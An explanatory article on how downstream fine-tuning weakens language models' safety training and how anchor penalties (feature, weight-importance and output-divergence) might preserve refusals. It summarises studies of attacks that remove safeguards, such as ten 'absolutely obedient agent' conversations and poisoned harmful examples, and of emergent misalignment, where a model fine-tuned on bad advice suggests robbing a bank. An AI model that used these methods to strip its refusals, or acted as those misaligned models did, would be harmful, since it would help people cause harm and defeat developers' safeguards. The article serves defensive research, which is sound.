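# Preserving safety behaviors through later fine-tuning with representation-level anchors

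## What does later fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't teach it to refuse anything reliably. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer intends. Developers usually train the model to imitate good answers in example conversations and also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kind of answer people prefer.

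Few safety-trained models stay unchanged. A hospital, a bank or a hobbyist trains the model further on their own examples to make it better at, say, coding or medical questions. This is called downstream fine-tuning. People do it on their own machines if the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine what it computes), and through a paid service if not. It often weakens the model's refusals of harmful requests, even when the new examples are harmless. One proposed remedy is to add a penalty during fine-tuning that grows as the model moves away from its safety-trained version. The idea comes from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones.

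### Layers, weights and forgetting

These models are stacks of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has 32. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers in this model, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers also call hidden states features or representations. The last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Full fine-tuning adjusts the weights in all the layers to make the answers in the new data more probable.

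Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than training all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each weight matrix it targets. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million weights, while a rank-8 correction to it has about 65,000, or 0.4% as many. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of a model's parameters.

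Neither procedure includes anything to preserve the model's refusals. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, a long-known problem in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, because the same weights serve both and the new training objective protects only the new one. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety training as the first task and downstream fine-tuning as the second. The goal is to learn the second task while keeping the error on the first about the same, but ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the error on the second.

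### The finding of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. One pass through the data was enough to compromise the models' safety. To measure this, they wrote a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the team reported the share of answers rated 5.

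For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on data meant to damage its safety training. One set had 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another had just 10 conversations, which contained no toxic content but taught the model that it was now an "absolutely obedient agent".

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, share rated 5 | Llama-2-7b-Chat, share rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
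| Dolly, 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 obedience examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

(The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation.)

Fine-tuning on harmless data such as Alpaca weakened safety training much less than fine-tuning on hostile data did, but the damage was still substantial, and the people doing the fine-tuning had no reason to expect it. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca worse, which suggests that the size of the weight changes is part of the cause. Qi and colleagues left open whether the model forgets its safety training or whether helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension and Alpaca pushes the model toward helpfulness.

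Later work confirms the effect and shows that its size depends heavily on the training recipe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning was harsh, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained four small models with LoRA for five passes. Safety generally got worse in the first pass or two and then improved, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began.

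Later fine-tuning may also override a model's safety training rather than erase it, which would make "forgetting" too strong a word. Guo and colleagues found that the damaged model still computes a signal favoring refusal when it reads a harmful request, but a signal favoring compliance outweighs it in the late layers. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of harmful requests answered back to zero. A model that had lost the knowledge would presumably need more examples.

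### Are some harmless examples worse than others?

Alpaca has tens of thousands of entries, and some may weaken a model's safety training more than others. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called LARF to find the ones that do. They first identified the layer on which refusal depends most by scaling each layer's weights up and down by 10 or 20% and counting how many borderline requests the model then refused. This was the 13th layer in the Llama 3 and 3.1 models and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. At that layer they computed two average hidden states, one for harmful requests followed by refusals and one for the same requests followed by compliant answers. They then scored each ordinary training example by how much closer it lay to the compliant average than to the refusing one.

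The scores predict damage rather well. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. After training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, it answered 18.5%. Training on the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked most dangerous raised the figure to 39%, while training on the 1,000 it ranked safest lowered it to zero. The dangerous examples don't look harmful, but they tend to be long answers laid out point by point. Of the top 1,000 for this model, 872 had that form, compared with 276 in an average thousand. The top 1,000 also averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 overall. Li and colleagues guess that training on long, point-by-point answers works against refusals because refusals are short, which is plausible.

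Filtering out such examples helps modestly. When Li and colleagues dropped the 2,000 worst-ranked of 10,000 coding examples instead of 2,000 random ones, the share of answers with the top harm rating fell from 14.5% to 10.25% for Llama 3.1 and from 37.5% to 31.5% for Qwen2.5. On math data, the share did not change for Llama 3.1. They say that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss.

Guo and colleagues go further and doubt that particular examples are the root cause of the safety loss. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by their gradients (the direction in which each example pushes the weights) and trained on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The models still answered more than half of the harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83% after training on random examples. In contrast, models trained on the thousand examples that LARF ranked safest answered none, and differences in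 ranking and training setup may explain some of the gap. In both studies, the choice of examples affected how much safety was lost, but neither gives much reason to think that a cleaner dataset would make protection during training unnecessary.

### Three kinds of downstream data

The fine-tuning data discussed so far has mostly been harmless. Two other cases need separate treatment because a method that works on harmless data may fail on them for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

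Fine-tuning data can be poisoned, meaning that a fraction of the examples are harmful requests with compliant answers. Alssum and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning on a version of Llama-2-7B that they had safety-trained themselves. After LoRA fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment, the model answered 6.2% of harmful requests. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the data, it answered 78.3%. On grade-school math, it answered 66.0% without the harmful examples and 76.7% with them, so the harmless math data accounted for most of the loss of safety.

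In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

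Evidence suggests that this misalignment is distinct from weakened refusals. Wang and colleagues got equally strong misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and so had little refusal training to lose. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause such misalignment and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, averaged 0.565 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, at 0.001. Refusal rates changed by about six percentage points at most, and rose slightly in all three Gemma models. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment.

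The three cases differ in what the training objective rewards. Learning to solve math problems doesn't require a model to answer requests for malware. If refusals weaken, that is a side effect of weight changes made for another purpose, and a different set of weights could in principle do the math equally well and still refuse. This is why the harmless case looks like forgetting. With poisoned data, the model can fit the harmful examples only by complying, so a penalty that preserves refusals has to stop it from learning part of its training set. Insecure code and bad advice also train against the old behavior, but against a different part of it. The requests are ordinary, but the answers contradict the developer's wider intention that the model be honest and useful. A penalty that covers only refusals might miss this change entirely. The ten obedience examples from 2023 don't fit neatly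 into any of the three cases, because they contain no harmful requests or bad advice but are designed entirely to override refusals.

### How researchers measure the damage

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A lower ASR means a safer model. Another language model, called the judge, classifies the answers as harmful or not, because there are thousands of them, too many to read by hand. The harmful score (HS) is a judge's rating of how harmful the output is. Some papers report it as an average on a scale of 1 to 5, as Qi and colleagues did, and others as a percentage, which makes it similar to an ASR.

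A model that refuses everything scores well on both measures, so a third measure, over-refusal, tracks the share of harmless requests that a model turns down because they look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The undefended model that Alssum and colleagues trained on poisoned math data had an over-refusal rate of only 1.3%, but it answered 76.7% of the harmful requests.

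Results from different papers can't be compared directly. Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HEx-PHI, the benchmark that grew out of the 2023 study, and both measured an initial ASR near 6%. After fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples, the first team measured 9% and the second 75%. The teams used different training setups and different judges (Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, for one and GPT-4o mini for the other), and the published results don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that even small changes in the fine-tuning setup produce surprising variance in safety results.

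The judge alone can greatly change the measured rate of harmful answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model and the answers fixed and reworded only the judge's instructions, in 12 versions that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks, while those in the middle often swapped. Judges also disagree more when the attack success rate (ASR) is higher. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two judges differed by 6.8 points on average, but by 12.3 points on undefended models and by two or less where a strong defense had brought the ASR close to zero. The choice of judge therefore affects how large a defense's benefit appears to be.

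Using one judge throughout is better but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of a single judge that overstates one system's attack success rate, at 60%, and understates another's, at 46%, because it makes different mistakes on each. Judges are prone to this kind of error with fine-tuned models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then answered harmful requests with single letters, many of which Llama Guard marked as unsafe.

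### What an anchor is

In the continual-learning approach, the developer saves a frozen copy of the safety-trained model, called the reference model, before downstream fine-tuning begins. Every penalty the approach adds to fine-tuning is an extra term in the training objective, called an anchor, that penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model in some measured quantity. The developer chooses what the anchor holds in place, on which prompts, and how strongly.

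An anchor can limit changes to the weights, the hidden states, or the next-token probabilities. The prompts can come from the downstream data, which requires no extra collection, or from a separate set of safety prompts, which someone has to collect and keep. Alssum and colleagues adapted three methods that combine these choices differently. Elastic weight consolidation anchors the weights, with the largest penalties for changing those that mattered most to the safety training. Their version of learning without forgetting anchors the last hidden state on the downstream data. Dark experience replay uses stored safety examples to anchor the raw scores from which the output probabilities are computed.

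An anchor's strength is a number that multiplies its penalty. At zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning. At a very high setting, the model barely moves from the reference, so it keeps its refusals but learns almost nothing new. A low attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without the model's score on its new task. Useful settings lie between these extremes, and they do not carry over from one anchor to another because a distance between weights and a distance between hidden states have different units.

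## How do feature, parameter and output anchors work?

At each step of fine-tuning with an anchor, the optimizer shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers a sum:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ × penalty

The factor λ is the anchor's strength. Let θ be the weights during training, θ₀ their values in the reference model, and δ = θ − θ₀ the change so far. For every kind of anchor, the penalty is zero when δ is zero. The kinds differ in how the penalty grows as the weights change, and in which changes leave it at zero.

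### Distance between hidden states

For a feature anchor, both models read the same anchor prompt x. At a chosen layer and token, the model in training has the hidden state h(x) and the reference model has h₀(x). The penalty is the squared distance between them, averaged over tokens and prompts:

‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of the reference state and the new state. If the reference state is (2, 0) and the new state is (1.5, 1), the differences are −0.5 and 1, and the penalty is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

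Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the loss, then turns this number into a pull on every weight that helped to produce h(x), which means the weights in the anchored layer and the layers before it. An anchor on the 13th layer of a 32-layer model therefore puts no pull on the last 19 layers, so fine-tuning can still change those layers to produce a different answer from the same hidden state. This is one reason to anchor several layers at once, as Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) do for image models in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*.

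### Distance between weights, scaled by importance

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They compare it to a set of springs, each of which ties one weight to its old value. The springs on important weights are stiffer:

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

The sum runs over every weight i, and Fᵢ is the stiffness of that weight's spring. Fᵢ is an average of squared rates of change. Each rate is how fast the log-probability of one possible output to an anchor prompt changes as weight i changes in the reference model. The average is over all possible outputs, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and over all anchor prompts. A large Fᵢ means that a small change in that weight alters the model's output probabilities a lot.

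Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. After plain training on a second task, the network forgot the first. With equally stiff springs on all the weights, it forgot much less but couldn't learn the second task properly. With stiffness set by Fᵢ, it remembered the first task and learned the second. They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn. Under plain training it never learned to play more than one. With EWC it learned several, but it did not match ten separately trained networks.

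The EWC penalty has a Bayesian justification. The old data make some settings of the weights more plausible than others, and EWC approximates this with a bell curve centered on θ₀, narrow for weights with a large Fᵢ and wide for the rest. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that curve, added to the new loss.

Fᵢ is hard to compute exactly because it averages over all possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so computing this average directly would take that many gradients at every position. Most people use only the output given in the dataset, which yields the empirical Fisher. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for correcting facts in language models, estimates it from 1,000 questions in the MMLU knowledge test, one question at a time.

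The shortcut can reduce accuracy. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) compared several ways of computing Fᵢ. On a sequence of five small image-classification tasks, a network ended with 69.5% average accuracy without EWC, 83.3% with the empirical version and 84.9% with the exact one. On an easier sequence, the versions scored about the same, but the best λ for one common shortcut was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact calculation. A λ copied from another paper is therefore of little use unless the code computes Fᵢ the same way.

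### Distance between output probabilities

An output anchor compares next-token probabilities. If the reference model gives token y the probability p₀(y) and the model in training gives it p(y), the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) × log( p₀(y) / p(y) )

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree. It becomes large when the new model gives very little probability to a token that the reference model considered likely.

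This anchor comes from a continual-learning method for image classifiers, *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016). The network has shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. Before training on a new task, Li and Hoiem run the old network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives to the old task's labels. During training, the new output layer learns the new labels while a penalty keeps the old output layer's probabilities on the same images close to the recorded ones. The method therefore needs no images from the old task. The penalty is a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. Before computing it, they take the square roots of both sets of probabilities and rescale them, so that 0.88 and 0.12 become 0.73 and 0.27 and the less likely labels count for more.

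A language model has one output layer, so training on downstream data changes the same next-token probabilities that the anchor is meant to preserve. The anchor therefore directly opposes the new learning. In Li and Hoiem's classifiers, the anchor and the new training labels applied to different outputs.

The name "Learning without Forgetting" can also mislead, because the version that Alssum and colleagues adapted for safety is a feature anchor. It is closer to Less Forgetting Learning, a method from the same period that froze the old output layer and discouraged changes in the shared features. Li and Hoiem found that their original Learning without Forgetting method learned the new task better than Less Forgetting Learning did.

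### What each anchor has to store

For a large model, feature, parameter and output anchors need considerably different amounts of memory. The figures here assume full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 separate anchor prompts of 200 tokens each, at two bytes per number.

| Anchor | What to save before fine-tuning | Size | Extra work at each training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, one layer | 4,096 numbers per token | 1.6 GB | Run the model on some anchor prompts |
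| EWC | An old value and an Fᵢ for every weight | 32 GB | A sum over the weights, with no prompts |
| Output KL | About 128,000 probabilities per token | 51 GB | Run the model on some anchor prompts |

The developer can keep the reference model, which takes 16 GB, and rerun it whenever the penalty is computed, instead of saving hidden states or probabilities. LoRA removes the need for a separate copy because the original weights stay frozen, so switching off the learned correction restores the reference model. The only overhead is then a second pass through the network. If the anchor prompts are the downstream examples, training already runs the model on them.

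EWC needs the prompts only once, which is an advantage. A developer could in principle publish the Fᵢ values along with the weights, and customers could then use the penalty without seeing the safety data. But EWC's memory use has long been a concern. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) calculated in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* that for one of Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit networks, EWC's extra numbers would take as much room as 1,465 of the training images. They proposed storing some old examples and anchoring the outputs on them instead. A few hundred examples were enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent, at least for small image classifiers.

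### What a small change in the weights costs

The three penalties look unrelated, but for a small δ they all reduce to the same kind of expression, a quadratic in δ.

The feature anchor is the easiest. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state, with one row for each coordinate and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes as that weight changes. For a small δ, the hidden state moves by approximately Jδ, so the squared distance is ‖Jδ‖², which is the same as δᵀJᵀJδ. Averaging over the anchor prompts, written E, gives

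feature penalty ≈ δᵀ E[JᵀJ] δ

*A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients* (Hsu, Smith and colleagues, 2022) sets out the steps for output KL. At δ = 0, the KL is zero because the two models are identical. Its slope there is also zero. This slope equals minus the sum of p₀(y) times the slope of log p(y), and at δ = 0 each of those products is the slope of p(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0.

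That leaves the curvature. Differentiating log p(y) twice produces two terms. One is the second derivative of p(y) divided by p(y), which vanishes from the weighted sum because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The other is minus the product of the gradient of log p(y) with itself. The minus signs cancel, and what remains is the Fisher information matrix F:

output KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E[ Σ p₀(y) g(y) g(y)ᵀ ]

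Here g(y) is the gradient of log p(y) at the reference weights. F has a row and a column for every weight, so for an 8-billion-parameter model it would have 64 billion billion entries, and nobody can store it. Its diagonal has only 8 billion, and the diagonal entries are exactly the Fᵢ of EWC. Dropping everything else gives

EWC = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ δᵢ²

EWC therefore approximates an output KL penalty by replacing the true divergence with a quadratic and the full Fisher matrix with its diagonal. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the same formula from a Bayesian argument.

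This holds for the exact Fisher. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the empirical Fisher instead preserves the loss on each old example. The difference matters for examples on which the model is already confident. Suppose the dataset's answer is a refusal and the model refuses with probability p. The example's contribution to the exact Fᵢ is proportional to p(1 − p), while its contribution to the empirical one is proportional to (1 − p)². At p = 0.88 these factors are about 0.106 and 0.014. At p = 0.999 they are about 0.001 and 0.000001. A well-trained model refuses blatantly harmful requests with near certainty, so a developer who estimates the empirical Fisher on such requests may get values close to zero.

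### Anchoring the final hidden state

The matrix in the middle of the quadratic form is E[JᵀJ] for the feature penalty and F for output KL. We can see exactly how the two differ at the last layer.

A matrix W, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. If the hidden state moves by a small Δh, the logits move by WΔh. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives the curvature of the KL divergence with respect to the logits as diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. For one token, then:

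output KL ≈ ½ Δhᵀ Wᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )W Δh

feature penalty = Δhᵀ Δh

The matrix between the two Δh's in the KL formula sets how heavily the KL penalizes a change in each direction. Directions that shift the odds among likely tokens get a large penalty. A direction that raises every logit by the same amount gets none, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Replacing this matrix with the identity matrix penalizes all directions equally and gives the feature penalty, up to a constant factor. The comparison assumes that fine-tuning leaves W unchanged. If W changes too, the output can shift even when the final hidden state doesn't.

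A feature anchor gives the same penalty to two changes in the hidden state if they cover the same squared distance, even if only one of them changes the model's behavior. Suppose a toy model has two possible responses, refusing and complying, and a hidden state with two coordinates, the first of which is the score for refusing minus the score for complying. At (2, 0), the refusal probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If fine-tuning moves the state to (2, 2), the squared distance is 4, but the refusal probability stays the same and the KL divergence is 0. If fine-tuning instead moves the state to (0, 0), the squared distance is also 4, but the refusal probability falls to 0.50 and the KL divergence is 0.88 × log(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × log(0.12/0.50), or about 0.33.

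Real models show the same mismatch. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final hidden states of ten open models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, either along the 5% of directions that move the logits least or by the same distance along random directions. Changes along the 5% moved the logits less than random changes did, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much, because these directions carry much of the difference between the model's leading candidates for the next word, such as "cup" and "glass" in a sentence about pouring milk. These averages depend heavily on a minority of texts, though, and changes along the 5% had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47 to 68% of texts, depending on the model.

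Weighting a feature anchor's coordinates by importance can make it much more effective. Hsu and colleagues trained image classifiers on five tasks in a row and compared an unweighted feature anchor with one that weighted each coordinate by its influence on the logits. Weighting raised average accuracy from 77.4% to 93.3% with ten classes in total, and from 70.5% to 73.7% with a hundred. Anchoring the logits themselves did better than either feature anchor, reaching 95.3% with ten classes and 78.3% with a hundred.

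Weighting all feature changes equally also penalizes changes that don't affect behavior. Suppose fine-tuning swaps the toy model's two coordinates, moving the state from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and W changes to match, so the score now comes from the second coordinate. The outputs stay the same, but the feature penalty is 8. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the general point that feature matching depends on how a network arranges its internal coordinates, while output matching does not. This is a bigger problem for two separately trained networks than for a model and its own reference copy, which start from the same arrangement.

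Penalizing equal feature changes equally can still be useful. The KL penalty for the same change depends on the prompt and on how confident the model is. If the toy model's refusal score starts at 7 instead of 2, a drop of 2 lowers the refusal probability only from 0.999 to 0.993, and the KL divergence is about 0.004. The feature anchor's penalty is 4, the same as for the drop from 2 to 0. An output anchor would allow most of this safety margin to be lost before its penalty grew much, while a feature anchor penalizes the loss from the start. Preserving the margin could help if a jailbreak or a later round of training lowers the score further.

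Anchoring the outputs also doesn't guarantee that the hidden states stay the same. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) finds that in typical cases a small KL divergence between two networks' outputs implies nothing useful about how similar their internal representations are. A developer who wants to preserve the internal features for their own sake has to anchor them directly, or at least anchor the logits. The same paper recommends using logits over KL.

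### What EWC's diagonal leaves out

EWC penalizes the change in each weight separately, as though the other weights had not changed. This matters in a second toy model, where the refuse-minus-comply score is the sum of two weights, θ₁ + θ₂, that both start at 1. The score is 2 and the refusal probability is again 0.88. Because the score depends equally on both weights, all four entries of F equal p(1 − p) = 0.105.

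| Change in (θ₁, θ₂) | New score | ½δᵀFδ, full matrix | EWC, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0.105 |
| (+1, +1) | 4 | 0.21 | 0.105 |

When one weight goes up and the other goes down by the same amount, the output does not change, but EWC penalizes both movements. When both go up together, their effects add, and EWC applies only half of the true second-order penalty. The same is true of a move of (−1, −1), which weakens the refusal. The gap grows with the number of weights. If the score were the sum of 100 weights and they all moved together by the same amount, EWC would apply a hundredth of the true second-order penalty.

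For a random change, in which each weight is as likely to go up as down, the diagonal is accurate on average because the cross terms cancel. Gradient descent instead moves many weights at once toward a common effect, and this is where the diagonal is least accurate. A feature or output anchor avoids this problem because it runs the whole model and measures the combined effect.

In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied emergent misalignment, measured how much of F lies off the diagonal. They trained an image generator small enough for the full matrix to fit in memory. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1.0 at every setting, about the same as for a matrix of zeros. This happened because nearly all training examples pushed the weights along the same line, so the weights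 acted together as in the toy model. They argue that this is specific to diffusion models. Language models may be less extreme, but nobody can check directly because they have billions of weights.

### Large updates

All of these comparisons rest on δ being small. The first toy model gives a sense of how quickly they go wrong.

| Move from (2, 0) | Refusal probability | Squared distance | Quadratic estimate of KL | True KL |
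|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, 0) | 0.98 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.50 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| (−4, 0) | 0.12 | 16 | 0.84 | 1.52 |

The quadratic estimate is too high for moves toward refusal and too low for moves away from it. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) explains why. The exact KL divergence is the gap between a curve, which in the toy model is log(1 + eˢ) for score s, and its tangent at the starting point. The curve bends most sharply at s = 0, where the model is undecided, but the quadratic estimate uses its smaller curvature at s = 2 throughout. For larger changes, the order of the two models in the formula also matters. For the move to (0, 0), KL(p₀ ‖ p) is 0.33 and KL(p ‖ p₀) is 0.43. The two agree for small changes, as Martens shows in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014).

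The error affects EWC much more than the other two. Feature and output anchors recompute the real distance at each training step, however far the model has moved, while EWC computes Fᵢ once, at the reference weights, and reuses it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar problem when they took a network trained on an Atari game and added noise only to those combinations of weights that, according to F, had no effect on the output. This hurt the network's score as much as noise spread over the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

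Benjamin and colleagues found that the distance a network's weights moved was a poor guide to how much its outputs changed, and that the ratio between the two shifted during training. From one pass through the data to the next, larger weight changes mostly went with smaller output changes. A stronger penalty keeps δ small and the algebra accurate, but the model learns less. The 100-example run by Guo and colleagues, which hurt the model's general knowledge as well as its refusals, was clearly outside the small-change range.

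### Prompts on which nothing is computed

Each formula averages over the anchor prompts, and the algebra implies nothing about any other prompt. If the anchor prompts are the downstream data and that data is grade-school math, the average includes no harmful requests.

Suppose that changing some weight by 1 moves the refusal score on harmful requests by 1, but moves the hidden states on math problems by only 0.1. Lowering that weight by 2 adds only (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04 to the feature distance on the math problems, while the refusal probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Measured on harmful prompts, the same change would add 4. Output KL on the math problems could be just as insensitive to the change. EWC has the same weakness at an earlier stage, because which weights count as important depends on the prompts used to estimate Fᵢ. *FisherEdit* uses MMLU questions, which identify the weights that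 matter for answering exam questions, and these may not be the ones that matter for refusing. *AlphaToken* (2026), which uses a diagonal penalty of this type in language models, treats the mismatch between the two sets of prompts as a source of error separate from the missing off-diagonal entries. It argues that the mismatch is small in practice because both sets are natural language, which seems optimistic for prompts as different as homework questions and requests for malware.

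Separate safety prompts include harmful requests in the average, but they can't cover everything either. The 1,000 prompts in the storage example contain 200,000 tokens, and each token fixes at most 4,096 numbers at the anchored layer. This gives at most about 820 million constraints on 8 billion weights, so full fine-tuning has at least 7 billion independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the anchored activations to first order. LoRA trains so few weights that the same prompts could in principle constrain all of them. The model needs some free directions to learn its new task, but some of them may also change how it responds to harmful requests unlike those in the anchor set.

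Matching outputs at one position in a prompt does not necessarily match them at the others. In one distillation experiment in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, training a network to match another's output only at the last token reduced the KL divergence there to 0.03, but the divergence over the full sequence was still around 6.

Whether protection spreads from the anchored prompts to others depends on how much of the network's computation they share, which only experiments can determine. Li and Hoiem acknowledged that images from a new task may be a poor sample of the old task's images, but found that anchoring on them still preserved much of the old performance. Both of their tasks used photographs, however, and a harmful request may have less in common with a math problem than two photographs have with each other.

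## Do feature anchors prevent forgetting outside safety?

Feature anchors come from work on image classifiers, where researchers usually call the technique feature distillation. They prevent much of the forgetting in these classifiers, and the best version barely reduces performance on the new task. For language models, there is less evidence outside safety, and some of it suggests that an anchor computed only on the new data won't preserve some behavior the developer wants to keep.

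### Matching the last layer

*Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Jung, Ju and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the earliest feature anchors. The method requires that the output layer's boundaries between classes not change and that the old images keep roughly the same features. Freezing the output layer keeps the boundaries fixed. Because the method assumes that the old images are no longer available, Jung and colleagues penalized the squared change in the top hidden layer's features on the new images, and tested whether this also protected the old images' features.

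In their main test, they took a small network that read handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and trained it further on photographed house numbers (SVHN). A year later, *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Jung, Ju and colleagues, 2017) added the rival anchors to the same test.

| Method | Handwritten digits (old) | House numbers (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 99.3% | 31.0% |
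| Plain fine-tuning | 59.9% | 87.8% |
| Training the output layer only | 67.4% | 52.0% |
| Penalty on distance between weights | 80.3% | 86.6% |
| EWC | 94.2% | 79.3% |
| Output anchor, adapted from Learning without Forgetting | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| Feature anchor, stronger | 97.4% | 83.8% |
| Feature anchor, weaker | 90.9% | 87.6% |

At the same accuracy on house numbers, the feature anchor kept 2.6 points more of the old skill than the output anchor. It also beat EWC on both tasks. The comparison is slightly uneven because the published results cover four strengths of the feature anchor but only one of each other method. In a second test, where training moved from color photographs to gray ones, the feature and output anchors scored within a point of each other.

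The row for training only the output layer shows that a network can forget even when its features do not change. That network lost about a third of its accuracy on the old digits because the layer that uses the features had changed. Jung and colleagues could freeze the output layer because both tasks had the same ten labels.

Most continual-learning problems introduce new labels. In *Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing*, Hou, Pan and colleagues (2019) addressed this case with a method now known as LUCIR. Their classifier stores one vector per class and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's features. They froze the old classes' vectors and penalized any change in the direction of the final features, but not in their length. They also tried preserving only the angles between features and class vectors, but this allows all of them to rotate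 together without penalty.

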